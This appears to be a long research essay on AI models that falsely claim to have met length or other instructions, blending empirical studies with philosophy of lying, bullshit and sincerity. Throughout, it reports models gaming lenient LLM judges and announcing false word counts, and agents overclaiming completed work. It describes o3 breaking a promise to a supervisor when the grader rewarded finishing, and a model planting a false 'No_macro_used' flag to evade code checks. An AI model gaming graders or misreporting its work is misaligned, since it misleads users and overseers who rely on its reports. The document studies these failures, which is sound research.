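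Wang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning alone, without either kind of preparation. The rate of claims in those models would show how much the teacher's answers contributed, but the paper reports that rate only for the two kinds of models that had preparation.

### Larger models and better judges

The models that learned to claim compliance in these two experiments had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and their judges were small by current standards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and better judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They measured the kind of mistake that would let compliance announcements earn reward, but didn't count the announcements themselves.

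They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that this judge had newly begun to credit and asked three frontier models whether the replies really met them. The table gives the share that all three rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
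| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. The strong judge made far fewer mistakes but still made some. The main results are for a 7-billion-parameter model. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern when they trained on medical questions with the weak judge, so a larger model doesn't seem to avoid the problem. The researchers trained each model once.

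They also sorted 53,447 of these mistakes by type. In about 35%, the judge had treated something missing or unstated as if it were there. A sentence like "a full derivation is provided" can lead a judge to make this mistake. In only about 3%, the judge accepted fewer items than the criterion required, but that may just be because medical and science rubrics rarely specify a number.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics went to criteria that reward a reply for including something, and only 8.6% to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. Under such a rubric, an announcement can earn points if the judge believes it and rarely loses any if the judge ignores it.

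Still, a lenient judge doesn't always produce compliance announcements. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same replies. On medical questions, the weaker judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Almost all of the weaker judge's errors favored the model. Yang and colleagues call these errors "overclaiming", meaning that the judge gave too much credit, not that the model claimed anything. Late in training, the replies were mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders. An announcement is only one of several easy ways to raise a judge's score, and a model may learn another one first.

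It's unclear how much of this applies to today's strongest judges. Empty openers rarely fooled o1 or Claude 4 Sonnet, which are both older models. But a reply with no content is much easier to spot than one with 187 words instead of 200, and the newer judges in *The Metanym Game* still disagreed by 41 words about the length of a short text.

### Do people reward it too?

Reward models learn from human preferences, so it matters how people react to these announcements, but none of these studies tests that. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three frontier judges with human medical and science graders, and found that the judges agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But that comparison measured agreement on whether a reply met a criterion, not whether a claim in the reply had influenced anyone.

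People can count, and the expert who compared the two college replies preferred the one with enough p's. But someone who has to rate dozens of long replies may not count. Lambert observes that training on human preferences tends to produce confident-sounding replies, which makes it plausible that raters sometimes accept a stated count without checking it.

The effect of an announcement on ratings probably depends on how far off the number is. Few people would notice that a text announced as 200 words has 187, so the announcement might raise its rating. A text announced as 1,350 words that has only 476 looks far too short, and the false number might lower its rating further. If so, human ratings would favor announcements only when they are close to correct. This could reward a model for tracking its length roughly, but not for counting exactly.

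Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups of raters the same 187-word reply, with the line "Word count: 200" for one group and without it for the other, and showing half of each group the real count. If the line raises ratings only among people who haven't seen the real count, they are rewarding the claim because they believe it. If it also raises ratings among people who know it's false, they must like something else about it, such as the impression that the model paid attention to the request.

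## Do models know when an announcement is false?

A grader can reward a false word count whether or not the model represents the error internally. Most transcripts show only the false claim, but one example from OpenAI also includes the model's reasoning before the claim and its answer when questioned afterwards.

### A letter with labelled sentences

In an example from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport. The sentences must alternate between 12 and 18 words, starting with 12. The model writes in its reasoning that it needs exact counts and that these are hard to guarantee, and adds, "We should approximate but may not be exact." It then writes the letter, with a number in brackets after each sentence.

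OpenAI prints three of the sentences. Splitting them at the spaces gives these counts:

| Sentence | Requested | Label | Actual words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear beloved patrons, colleagues, and fellow lovers of food and folly." | 12 | (12) | 11 |
| "Yesterday I exchanged my indispensable tasting spoon..." | 18 | (18) | 19 |
| "The sport is tennis, a dance..." | 12 | (12) | 20 |

In the second sentence, "wine" is the eighteenth word and "cellar" is the nineteenth and last. In the third, "instantly" is the twelfth word and eight more follow. Every label gives the requested word count instead of the actual one, so the weight on the actual text is zero each time.

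OpenAI then asked the model for a "confession", a separate report on whether the reply had followed its instructions. OpenAI had trained the model to write these reports honestly. In this one, the model wrote that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words and that the reply had not met the length rule.

OpenAI marks the user's request as translated and the confession as paraphrased, and Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, mark the whole example as translated. If the model wrote the letter in another language, the original word counts may differ from mine in the table by a word or more. Translation could easily create a one-word error, but it is less likely to turn a 12-word sentence into a 20-word one while leaving the two sentences before it within a word of their targets.

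The tennis sentence is also called sentence 2 in the confession, as if the greeting didn't count. Without the greeting, the first sentence is the one about the spoon, which has 19 words, so the confession is right either way.

### What were the labels for?

OpenAI thinks the model added the labels to trick the grader, and the training history supports this. Barak and colleagues explain that they had trained the model on tasks with a word count for each sentence, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned that labels such as "(12)" could make the judge accept a sentence with the wrong number of words. The judge caught fewer failures as training went on.

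So the labels probably earned reward, but that doesn't show what the model was trying to do in this letter. Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded habit more common even if the model has no concept of a grader. Neither a grader nor a plan to add labels appears in the printed excerpts of the reasoning.

The labels could also be a planning device, with "(12)" recording the target length instead of the actual one. They would help the model track whether the next sentence should have 12 or 18 words, and the first two sentences are only a word off. But the third is far off, and planning notes would be out of place in a chef's letter.

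If the labels are a template, the model copied the pattern of 12 and 18 from the request and would have written the same numbers after sentences of any length. This fits all three labels. The training with the weak judge explains why the model added labels to a letter at all, which the template alone doesn't, so the template and a learned way to get past the grader could be the same habit.

The reasoning best supports another reading, that the model stated exact counts in the labels despite having acknowledged it was unsure of them. It had written that the counts might not be exact, yet it put "(12)" and not "(about 12)". However, it wrote this before the letter, as a prediction that some sentences might have the wrong number of words. It had not discovered that the tennis sentence had 20.

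So I think the model left its doubt out of the reply, but nothing in the printed example shows that it had the right count when it wrote the wrong one.

### Four states of knowledge

Suppose a model writes 187 words and ends with "Word count: 200". It could be in any of four states:

- **No information:** nothing in the network or the conversation indicates that the text is short.
- **Unused information:** something does indicate this, but it has no effect on the announcement.
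- **Known uncertainty:** the model has registered that the number may be wrong.
- **Known falsehood:** the model has registered that the number is wrong, and states it anyway.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, where a system states something it assesses as false, from incompetence, where it states something false that it assesses as true. Neither description fits a model that never assessed the count. The document does call honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers can't tell what a model assesses as true.

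Different kinds of evidence would point to each state:

| State | Reasoning text | Later questions | Internal probes | Changed stakes or grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | No count and no doubt | Quick answers are no better than guesses | Probes can't tell true counts from false ones | The model may drop its announcements, but true and false ones equally |
| Unused information | A rough length may appear | Quick answers are better than the announced numbers | A probe recovers the length, but the announcement doesn't follow it | Higher stakes may make the announcements more accurate |
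| Known uncertainty | Doubt about the count | Confidence is lower for wrong numbers | A probe predicts which numbers are wrong | The model hedges or drops wrong numbers first |
| Known falsehood | A correct count, then a different announcement | The model gives the right count without recounting | Internal activity marks the statement as false | The model gives the true number when it expects the grader to count |

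One reply can mix these states. The signals that probes have found inside networks track length only roughly, so they may not distinguish the 11-word greeting from a 12-word one, but even a rough signal should distinguish a 20-word sentence from a 12-word one. The first label in the chef's letter may therefore reflect missing information and the third unused information, though confirming this would require probing the model as it wrote.

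The hardest line to draw is between unused information and known falsehood. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes is false. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes:

1. The conversation contains clear evidence, such as a tool result.
2. The model gives a different answer once researchers remove the pressure or incentive to make the claim.
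3. The model did well in training that required it to absorb the fact.

If a counting tool has returned 187 and the model then announces 200, the first test settles whether the model knows the announcement is false. Without a tool, the conversation still contains the 187 words, which are in a sense clear evidence of their number. For word counts, though, I think evidence should qualify only if it includes the number or the model has already worked the number out, since we wouldn't say that someone who has read a page knows how many words are on it.

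### Why a later admission proves little

The usual way to find out what a model believes is to ask it under neutral conditions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is under no direct pressure to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. This works well for facts from training, because a model that can name the capital of France under neutral conditions presumably had that information a minute earlier too.

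A word count is different, because the question itself can make the model count. The confession about the chef's letter looks like a fresh check. Its key line begins "So first sentence does not appear to have 12 words", which sounds like the end of some working. (The wording is a paraphrase, so I wouldn't put much weight on "So".)

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case. An agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that had happened, the agent listed the directory, found the six old files and the four new ones, and corrected the total to 10. It admitted the error because it had just looked, and nothing in the account suggests that it had the right total before. Adding the four new files twice gives 14, so the error looks more like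 a slip than a lie.

By the end of OpenAI's training, the model admitted nearly all its failures on the word-count tasks. It could have found those failures by rereading its reply and counting the words, so the confessions aren't strong evidence that it knew about them while writing. OpenAI also found that confessions remained accurate when the model had answered without written reasoning, so they don't depend on doubts it wrote down at the time.

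OpenAI adds that when confessions fail, the model is usually confused about the instructions or unaware of its mistake. That seems plausible, but a successful confession doesn't show that the model deceived deliberately, because a model that made an honest mistake and then counted carefully would confess in the same way.

Models can also admit to falsehoods that checks don't confirm. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), researchers had agents talk to one another, then asked the speaker whether it had believed everything it said. In 2,768 transcripts, the speaker admitted to a falsehood although a separate check had found none. The researchers then reviewed the statements the speakers had listed, and in 1,973 of those transcripts (71%), none was verifiably false.

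One approach is to treat the false claims an agent acknowledges as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the unacknowledged ones as an upper bound on hallucination. For word counts, I don't think the lower bound holds. An agent asked whether it believed its text was 200 words when it said so may recount, find 187, and wrongly conclude that it had known the claim was false.

We can test whether a model's admission draws on private information by comparing the model with an outside observer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict their own behavior and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own states. The same comparison would work for the chef's letter. If another model can report the missed counts just as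 well from the transcript, the confession is evidence about the text but not about what the writer knew. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on its internal activity from when it wrote the answer, but they leave open how much this helps.

Researchers could also stop the model from writing out a count by asking "Was that label right?" immediately after the label and requiring a one-word answer. If the model that wrote the text answered more accurately than an outside model under the same restriction, it probably already had some information about whether the label was right.

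A model's failure to report an error doesn't prove ignorance either. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to keep certain ingredients out of its dishes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score when asked to list its constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. When researchers questioned the model another way, its answers were more accurate than a probe of its network. For length, however, Dong and colleagues found that probes far outperformed the models' own estimates, so neither method is reliably better.

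### Evidence from the time of the claim

Reasoning text can show that a model noticed a problem before it made a claim. The agents in *Trilemma* (2026) had to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. Many noticed in their reasoning that they were being deceptive, then rationalized the deception. For a word count, the equivalent would be reasoning such as "this is 187, but headings probably count". The chef's letter has only a general doubt that would apply to every sentence.

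The closest thing to a knowingly false announcement comes from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic gave the model a task and told it not to use macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set an otherwise unused variable called `No_macro_used` to `True`.

The model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into text, and at this point the tool produced phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

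This is better evidence than the chef's letter that the model knew its statement was false, partly because it had written the macros itself and didn't need to count anything. But Anthropic describes such cases as rare and didn't test whether the internal activity caused the false marker. A translation of internal activity can also be wrong.

Probes could in principle show whether a model knows its announcement is false, even when the text doesn't. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though one of them did have it. Their probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial almost perfectly, although the transcripts looked the same. But Anthropic had reported earlier, in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, that probes for truth did worse than asking a model whether its own statements were truthful. Asking scored 0.82 on average, where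 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe for false word counts would need a control, because it might detect a short text instead of a known error. Researchers could use the same 187-word text and the same closing line, "Word count: 200", in two conversations, one where a counting tool has returned 187 and another where a faulty tool has returned 200. The announcement is false both times, but the model has clear evidence against it only in the first conversation. If the probe's score is higher there, the probe is responding to more than the length of the text.

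A model's uncertainty may be harder to detect from what it says. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), Qwen models rated from 0 to 9 how confident they were that they would follow an instruction, and they tended to be overconfident. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) instead uses probes inside the network to predict success before the model writes anything, and compares them with simple predictors based on the prompt's words or length. The comparison matters because a predictor could learn that requests for exact counts usually fail, without having any information about the particular reply.

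### Agents that claim to have read everything

Coding agents provide much more data on models' false claims about their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested twelve models on file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). The files fitted within what each model could read at once, and a file counted as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent still missed at least one file. These are the reports from those 774 runs:

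| What the agent reported | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| No mention of the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| An incomplete review | 152 | 19.6% |

The agents' own records contradicted their claims of a complete review, so the information was available. Yet agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If the agents had based their claims on the records, those that had read little should have made them much less often. The agents appear not to have used the information, which resembles a claimed word count that stays at 200 whatever the length of the text.

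In some runs, the agent could still know that its claim is false. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid this question, and their definition of overclaiming doesn't require judging intent. A record of the files an agent opened doesn't show which ones it missed, so the agent has to compare the record with the full list, just as it has to count words that are already on the page.

Some agents also passed part of the work to other agents, and an agent can honestly repeat a false report from a helper. This can't be the main cause of the misleading reports, because in a separate experiment the GPT models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading nearly every time, whether the researchers required helpers or banned them.

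Smyth and colleagues offer two training-based explanations that don't require the model to know its claim is false. Graders may have rewarded reports that sounded complete. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, which left no false reports for training to penalize. The second case resembles a set of sample replies that all have exactly the requested length, so that announcing that length is never wrong.

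Other studies of agents' reports have the same limit. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that regrades failed runs and labels a claim of success a "lie" if the failure is confirmed, but says this doesn't show "that the agent knew it was" false. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 real work reports. In a separate part of their study, an agent wrote "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." That line shows that the check ran, but not whether it found errors. The agent may simply have misread its evidence.

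### Changing what the model expects from the grader

If a model makes a false claim to get past a grader, the claim should change when the model expects a different grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this idea on promises in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads about them in its prompt may suspect a test.

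Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a coding task where breaking the promise helped:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A fixed phrase wouldn't vary with that expectation. But an agent can easily tell which tool it has used, while counting words takes work. To show that a model knows its stated word count is false, experimenters using Højmark and colleagues' method would also have to control what the model knows about the text, in addition to what it expects from the grader.

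Suppose the text has 187 words, the user asked for 200, and the model can't edit the text before stating its length. These are the numbers we should expect:

| What produces the number | Tool reports 187, model expects code to count | Tool reports 187, model expects a judge that can't count | Tool wrongly reports 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| An honest report of the tool's result | 187 | 187 | 200 |
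| A known falsehood aimed at the grader | 187 | 200 | 200 |

When the tool's result stays the same, only an announcement the model knows is false changes with the grader. Without the tool, a switch from 200 to 187 would be ambiguous, because a model that expects code to count the words might start counting them carefully itself.

To test for known uncertainty, the experimenter could remove the tool and penalize a wrong count more than a missing one. If the model then omits mostly wrong counts, it had some information about which ones to doubt. If it omits right and wrong counts equally often, it has only general caution, as in the chef's letter, which says the counts "may not be exact".

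## Is a false announcement insincere?

Whether a false word count is insincere depends on what kind of statement it is and what the speaker believes. Someone whose watch has stopped will give the wrong time in good faith. A true statement can also be insincere. Suppose a writer believes that an essay has 187 words but tells the editor it has 200. If the writer miscounted and the essay does have 200, the statement is true but still insincere.

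### Conditions for promises and assertions

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin studied performatives, which are utterances that do something instead of describing something. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence" in the right circumstances is making a bet, not reporting one. Austin thought performatives could go wrong in two main ways. In a misfire, the act doesn't happen at all, for instance when someone with no authority tries to name a ship. In an abuse, the act happens but the speaker lacks the thoughts or intentions that should go with it. For example, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it is insincere but has still promised.

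Austin rejected the excuse that a speaker said the words without inner commitment. He cited Euripides' Hippolytus, who protests that his tongue swore but his heart did not, and replied that our word is our bond. He saw a parallel in plain statements, because saying that the cat is on the mat implies that you believe it.

John Searle, who had studied at Oxford when Austin taught there, turned these ideas into lists of conditions in *Speech Acts* (1969). In simplified form, three of them are:

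| | Promise | Assertion | Greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A future act by the speaker | Any proposition | None |
| Background | The hearer wants the act, which wouldn't obviously happen anyway | The speaker has evidence for the proposition | The speaker has just met the hearer |
| Sincerity | The speaker intends to do it | The speaker believes it | No condition |
| What it counts as | Taking on an obligation | Vouching that the proposition is true | Polite recognition |

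Evidence and belief are separate conditions for an assertion. If someone guesses a word count and believes the guess, they are careless but sincere. Searle also held that an assertion expresses a belief whether or not the speaker has it. "Word count: 200" therefore expresses the belief that the text has 200 words, however the line was produced.

### The preface and the closing count

"Here are exactly 100 words:" has the grammar of an assertion. But if a model writes it before any draft exists, it works more like "I will now write exactly 100 words". On that reading, a model that then writes 93 words has broken a promise, and people often break promises they made sincerely.

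A sincere promise also requires believing that you can keep it, because, as Searle noted, intending to do something involves believing that you can do it. A builder who has never finished a house in a week can't sincerely promise to finish one in that time. If a model has registered that it can't reliably write 1,350 words, it can sincerely offer only to aim for that length.

The announcement also can't be read as a promise once the text is finished. A person who had written 93 words would go back and change the opening line before sending it. A model usually can't take back words the user has already seen, but it can add "this came to 93 words" at the end. If it doesn't, the opening line still reads as a description of the text below it. If the model drafted the text in its hidden reasoning first, the opening line was an assertion from the start.

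A closing word count is an assertion, however the model came to produce it. ChatGPT promised the Language Log blogger a text within the target range, then announced "approximately 800" words, in effect admitting to breaking that promise.

### Is it only a formula?

If "here are exactly 100 words" is a conventional phrase like the "yours sincerely" that ends a formal letter, it asserts nothing and can't be insincere. People aren't accused of lying when they write "yours sincerely". In Searle's terms, the phrase is like a greeting, with no content to believe and so no sincerity condition. The "Certainly!" that opens many chatbot replies is similar.

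The number makes it hard to treat the announcement as a set phrase like "yours sincerely", which nobody can sensibly contradict. If a chatbot writes "Of course!" instead of "Certainly!", the user learns nothing different, but changing "exactly 100 words" to "exactly 90 words" gives them different information. They can check it, and may use it to decide whether to cut the essay or submit it. They can also dispute it, for example by answering ChatGPT's claim of 1,350 words with "No, it has 476".

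A better comparison for the formula view is the box people tick to say "I have read and agree to the terms". The claim to have read the terms could be checked, it is often false, and the company that wrote it probably doesn't expect it to be true. In practice, ticking the box counts as consent, and hardly anyone treats it as a report of reading. So checkable content isn't enough to show that a form of words still works as an assertion, because somebody also has to rely on it.

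Compliance announcements could also become polite formulas if every user learned to ignore them. Judging by complaints on OpenAI's forum, that hasn't happened yet. RidleyRH complained that ChatGPT had "verified" the length of chapters that were too short, which would make little sense as a complaint about a polite formula. People who ask for an exact count also tend to have a reason, such as a limit on an application form.

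Vague assurances are harder to judge. "I hope this helps" is a formula. "This meets all your requirements" sounds like one, but its content depends on the request. If the user asked for 200 words and three examples, the sentence implies that the reply has both, and it is false if either is missing.

### Statements made without regard to truth

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, describes something between a formula and a lie. A bullshitter doesn't care whether his statement is true, whereas a liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it. In a passage quoted by Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshit need not be false, but that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

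This describes many closing counts well. "Word count: 200" looks like the result of counting. If nothing counted the words, the line misleads readers about where the number came from, even if the text happens to have 200 words. The counts from GLM-4-9B-Chat, which repeated the request, were of this kind.

One of Frankfurt's examples is less convincing. Fania Pascal, recovering from having her tonsils out, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Most people would side with Pascal, because nobody was going to rely on her words as a report about dogs, whereas a user may well rely on a model's word count.

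In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot's false statements are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. They reason that the programs can't be concerned with truth and that their designers built them to produce text that looks as if it could be true or false. They think the choice of word matters because descriptions of a technology, including metaphors, shape how policymakers and the public understand it.

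"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do, while soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth. The paper argues that language models clearly produce at least the soft kind. Whether they produce the hard kind depends on whether a model can have intentions.

Their argument covers everything a model writes, which seems too broad. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), Sarah Fisher argues that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that it can avoid this with the right safeguards. The evidence on word counts fits her view better, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the length of its 16-word reply but probably took the total for its 1,024-word reply from the request. Frankfurt's term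 therefore seems to fit the announcement about the longer reply better than it fits the model.

### Measuring indifference

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tried to turn Frankfurt's idea into something measurable. The researchers tested models on two existing sets of tasks, one about a marketplace and one about political neutrality, and on 2,400 new scenarios involving 100 different AI assistants. They looked for four forms of bullshit. The study wasn't about word counts, but compliance announcements can take all four forms:

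| Form | What it means | Example of an announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent words with little content | "A carefully crafted piece, tailored to your needs" |
| Paltering | A true statement that misleads | "I kept your 200-word limit in mind", below a text of 260 words |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids commitment | "This should be closer to your target word count" |
| Unverified claims | A confident claim with no support | "Word count: 200", when nothing counted the words |

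The third example comes from a real conversation between ChatGPT and the Language Log blogger. It was vague, and also false because the new version was further from the target than the previous one.

The study found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made bullshit significantly worse. Having models reason step by step before answering increased some forms of it, especially empty rhetoric and paltering. Reasoning alone may therefore not fix false announcements, since a model can reason at length without counting anything.

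The researchers also defined a Bullshit Index, which compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it makes the statement. An index of 0 means that the claims depend entirely on the beliefs, and an index of 1 means that they have nothing to do with each other. Here is how it would work for 100 invented replies. The model's internal estimate is that 50 of them have the requested length and 50 don't:

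| Type of model | Announces success when it estimates a hit | Announces success when it estimates a miss | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly influenced by its estimate | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Template | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Consistent liar | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −1 | 0 |

A consistent liar gets the same index as an honest model. This fits Frankfurt's account, in which a liar also has to keep track of the truth. A low index therefore can't show that a model is honest, and we need the sign of r to tell an honest model from a consistent liar.

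For word counts, the index has a further limit. If a model has no information about the length of its text, its belief is the same for every reply and the correlation is undefined. The correlation is also undefined if the model announces success every time. The index can therefore detect a model that ignores information it has, but it can't measure indifference in a model without that information. Researchers would also have to measure the belief without prompting the model to count.

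### When it would be a lie

On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive someone. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intent to deceive, because people also tell lies that they know nobody will believe. Either way, the speaker must believe the statement is false.

A false word count would meet that part of the definition if the model had taken in a counting tool's result and then announced a different number. The closest case so far is Claude Mythos Preview's false claim that it hadn't used macros.

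If the model has registered only that it doesn't know the count, "exactly 200 words" isn't a lie in this sense, because the model doesn't believe the number is wrong. The statement is still insincere by Searle's conditions, because it expresses a belief the model doesn't have. The word "exactly" makes this worse by ruling out the doubt the model has registered, whereas "about 200 words" might have been sincere.

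The labels in the chef's letter may have been insincere without being lies. This is the case if they were claims about the finished sentences and the model's earlier doubt about the counts still applied when it wrote them.

### Can a speaker without beliefs be insincere?

All of this assumes that the speaker has beliefs, and many people doubt that language models do. If a model has none, it fails Searle's sincerity condition every time it asserts something, including when it answers that Paris is the capital of France. Calling all its statements insincere would not help separate the bad ones from the good ones. It seems better to keep "insincere" for a mismatch between the belief a statement expresses and the speaker's state of mind. A speaker with no state of mind, like a speaking clock, is then neither sincere nor insincere.

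Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding idea of belief. He argued that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having them. Suppose a tool tells a model that its text has 187 words, and the model then adds 13 words to reach 200. By Dennett's standard, the model believed that the text had 187 words. A model with no information about its text's length has no belief about that length, even if it has other beliefs. So we can't settle the question for language models as a whole, and the answer may differ even between two announcements in the same conversation.

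Frankfurt's concept has a similar problem, because indifference sounds like an attitude. A thermometer isn't indifferent to the truth just because it can't care about it. Hicks and colleagues partly avoid this by pointing to what the designers built the programs to do, but that moves some of the responsibility from the programs to their designers.

### Why a template is no excuse

Suppose a flour mill has a machine that prints "1 kg" on every bag without weighing it. The printer has no beliefs, and its label is purely a template. If a bag holds 800 grams, the label is false and has misled the buyer, though perhaps nobody at the mill has lied. The mill could explain that the printer puts the same words on every bag, but the buyer would still have too little flour.

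The mill's fixed label is fine if the machine that fills the bags is accurate, because the mill then has good evidence that the label will be true. A chatbot could likewise use a template that ends its replies with "100 words" if its method of writing hit that length almost every time. With the models that Zhan and colleagues tested, such a line would have been wrong about half the time, even for very short answers.

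A speaker who does have beliefs can be at fault for relying on a template. An accountant who copies "I have checked the enclosed figures" from an old letter, without checking them, has made a false statement about what he did. He can't defend it by saying that accountants always write that, because Austin's answer to Hippolytus, that our word is our bond, applies to him too.

If the model has no beliefs, it is natural to ask whether the company that trained it is responsible for the false sentence. The company chose the training examples and the graders and decided to release the model, though it neither wrote the sentence nor saw it. Its responsibility grows once it knows about the problem. OpenAI's own researchers have described how training with a grader that was bad at counting led a model to add false labels. A company that knows this and still releases such a model hasn't lied about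 any particular text, but it is responsible for a known defect.

A general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes doesn't remove much of this responsibility, because users can't tell from it which statements to doubt, and an exact number looks like something that has been checked. Businesses that build products on a model share the responsibility if they advertise exact word counts without testing them. The company's responsibility doesn't settle whether the model was insincere, just as an employer can be liable for an employee's false statement whether or not the employee believed it.

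### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic uses its constitution in training. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, from performative ones, which both sides know aren't the speaker's own view. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives arguing as devil's advocate and playing a character as examples of performative assertion. The constitution's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions.

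Anthropic uses "performative" in a different sense from Austin. Its category is closer to an actor's lines on a stage, which Austin set aside as a special use of language.

A word count for the user's benefit is a sincere assertion in Anthropic's sense, because the user has no reason to think that the model is playing a part. The chef's letter, although it came from an OpenAI model, shows how sincere and performative assertions can mix. The sentence "Yesterday I exchanged my indispensable tasting spoon" is performative, because the user asked the model to write as a chef. But a chef wouldn't write the "(18)" after that sentence in a letter to his patrons. It looks like information about the letter, so the fictional setting doesn't excuse it. A count would be performative if the user had asked for a comic story about a chatbot that can't count.

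*Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" the people it deals with. A model that doesn't register its error does neither. But the document also says Claude should be calibrated, which means expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports. A model that says "exactly 200 words" without counting is poorly calibrated whether or not it knows the number is wrong, and it can be poorly calibrated even when the number is right.

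OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates lying by commission, which means making intentionally untrue statements, from lying by omission, which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The second category is wider than the traditional definition of a lie. Under this definition, a model lies by omission if it has registered that its count may be wrong and deliberately leaves this out, at least when the count matters to the user.

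Other parts of that version apply to a model that is simply mistaken. It lists "execution errors" as a kind of risk separate from misaligned goals, and recommends expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce their impact. It also says that a model should be forthright about its confidence, capabilities and actions, and explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. These requirements apply whether or not the model intends to deceive.

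In that version, the rule against lying is a default that users and developers can override only explicitly. A user who asks for exactly 200 words hasn't given the model permission to claim falsely that it wrote 200. The request may make the phrase more likely, as the template explanation predicts, but it doesn't make a false claim acceptable under OpenAI's rule.

OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October 2026 version organizes the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A false closing count can violate all three parts of this, since "Word count: 200" implies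 that the model counted, knows the result and has no doubts about it.

The list of risks in OpenAI's updated Model Spec combines misaligned goals and execution errors into one category, failures that originate with the model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz says he would have preferred to keep them separate. The distinction is useful for false announcements, because a better way to count would help a model that miscounts but not one that hides a correct count.

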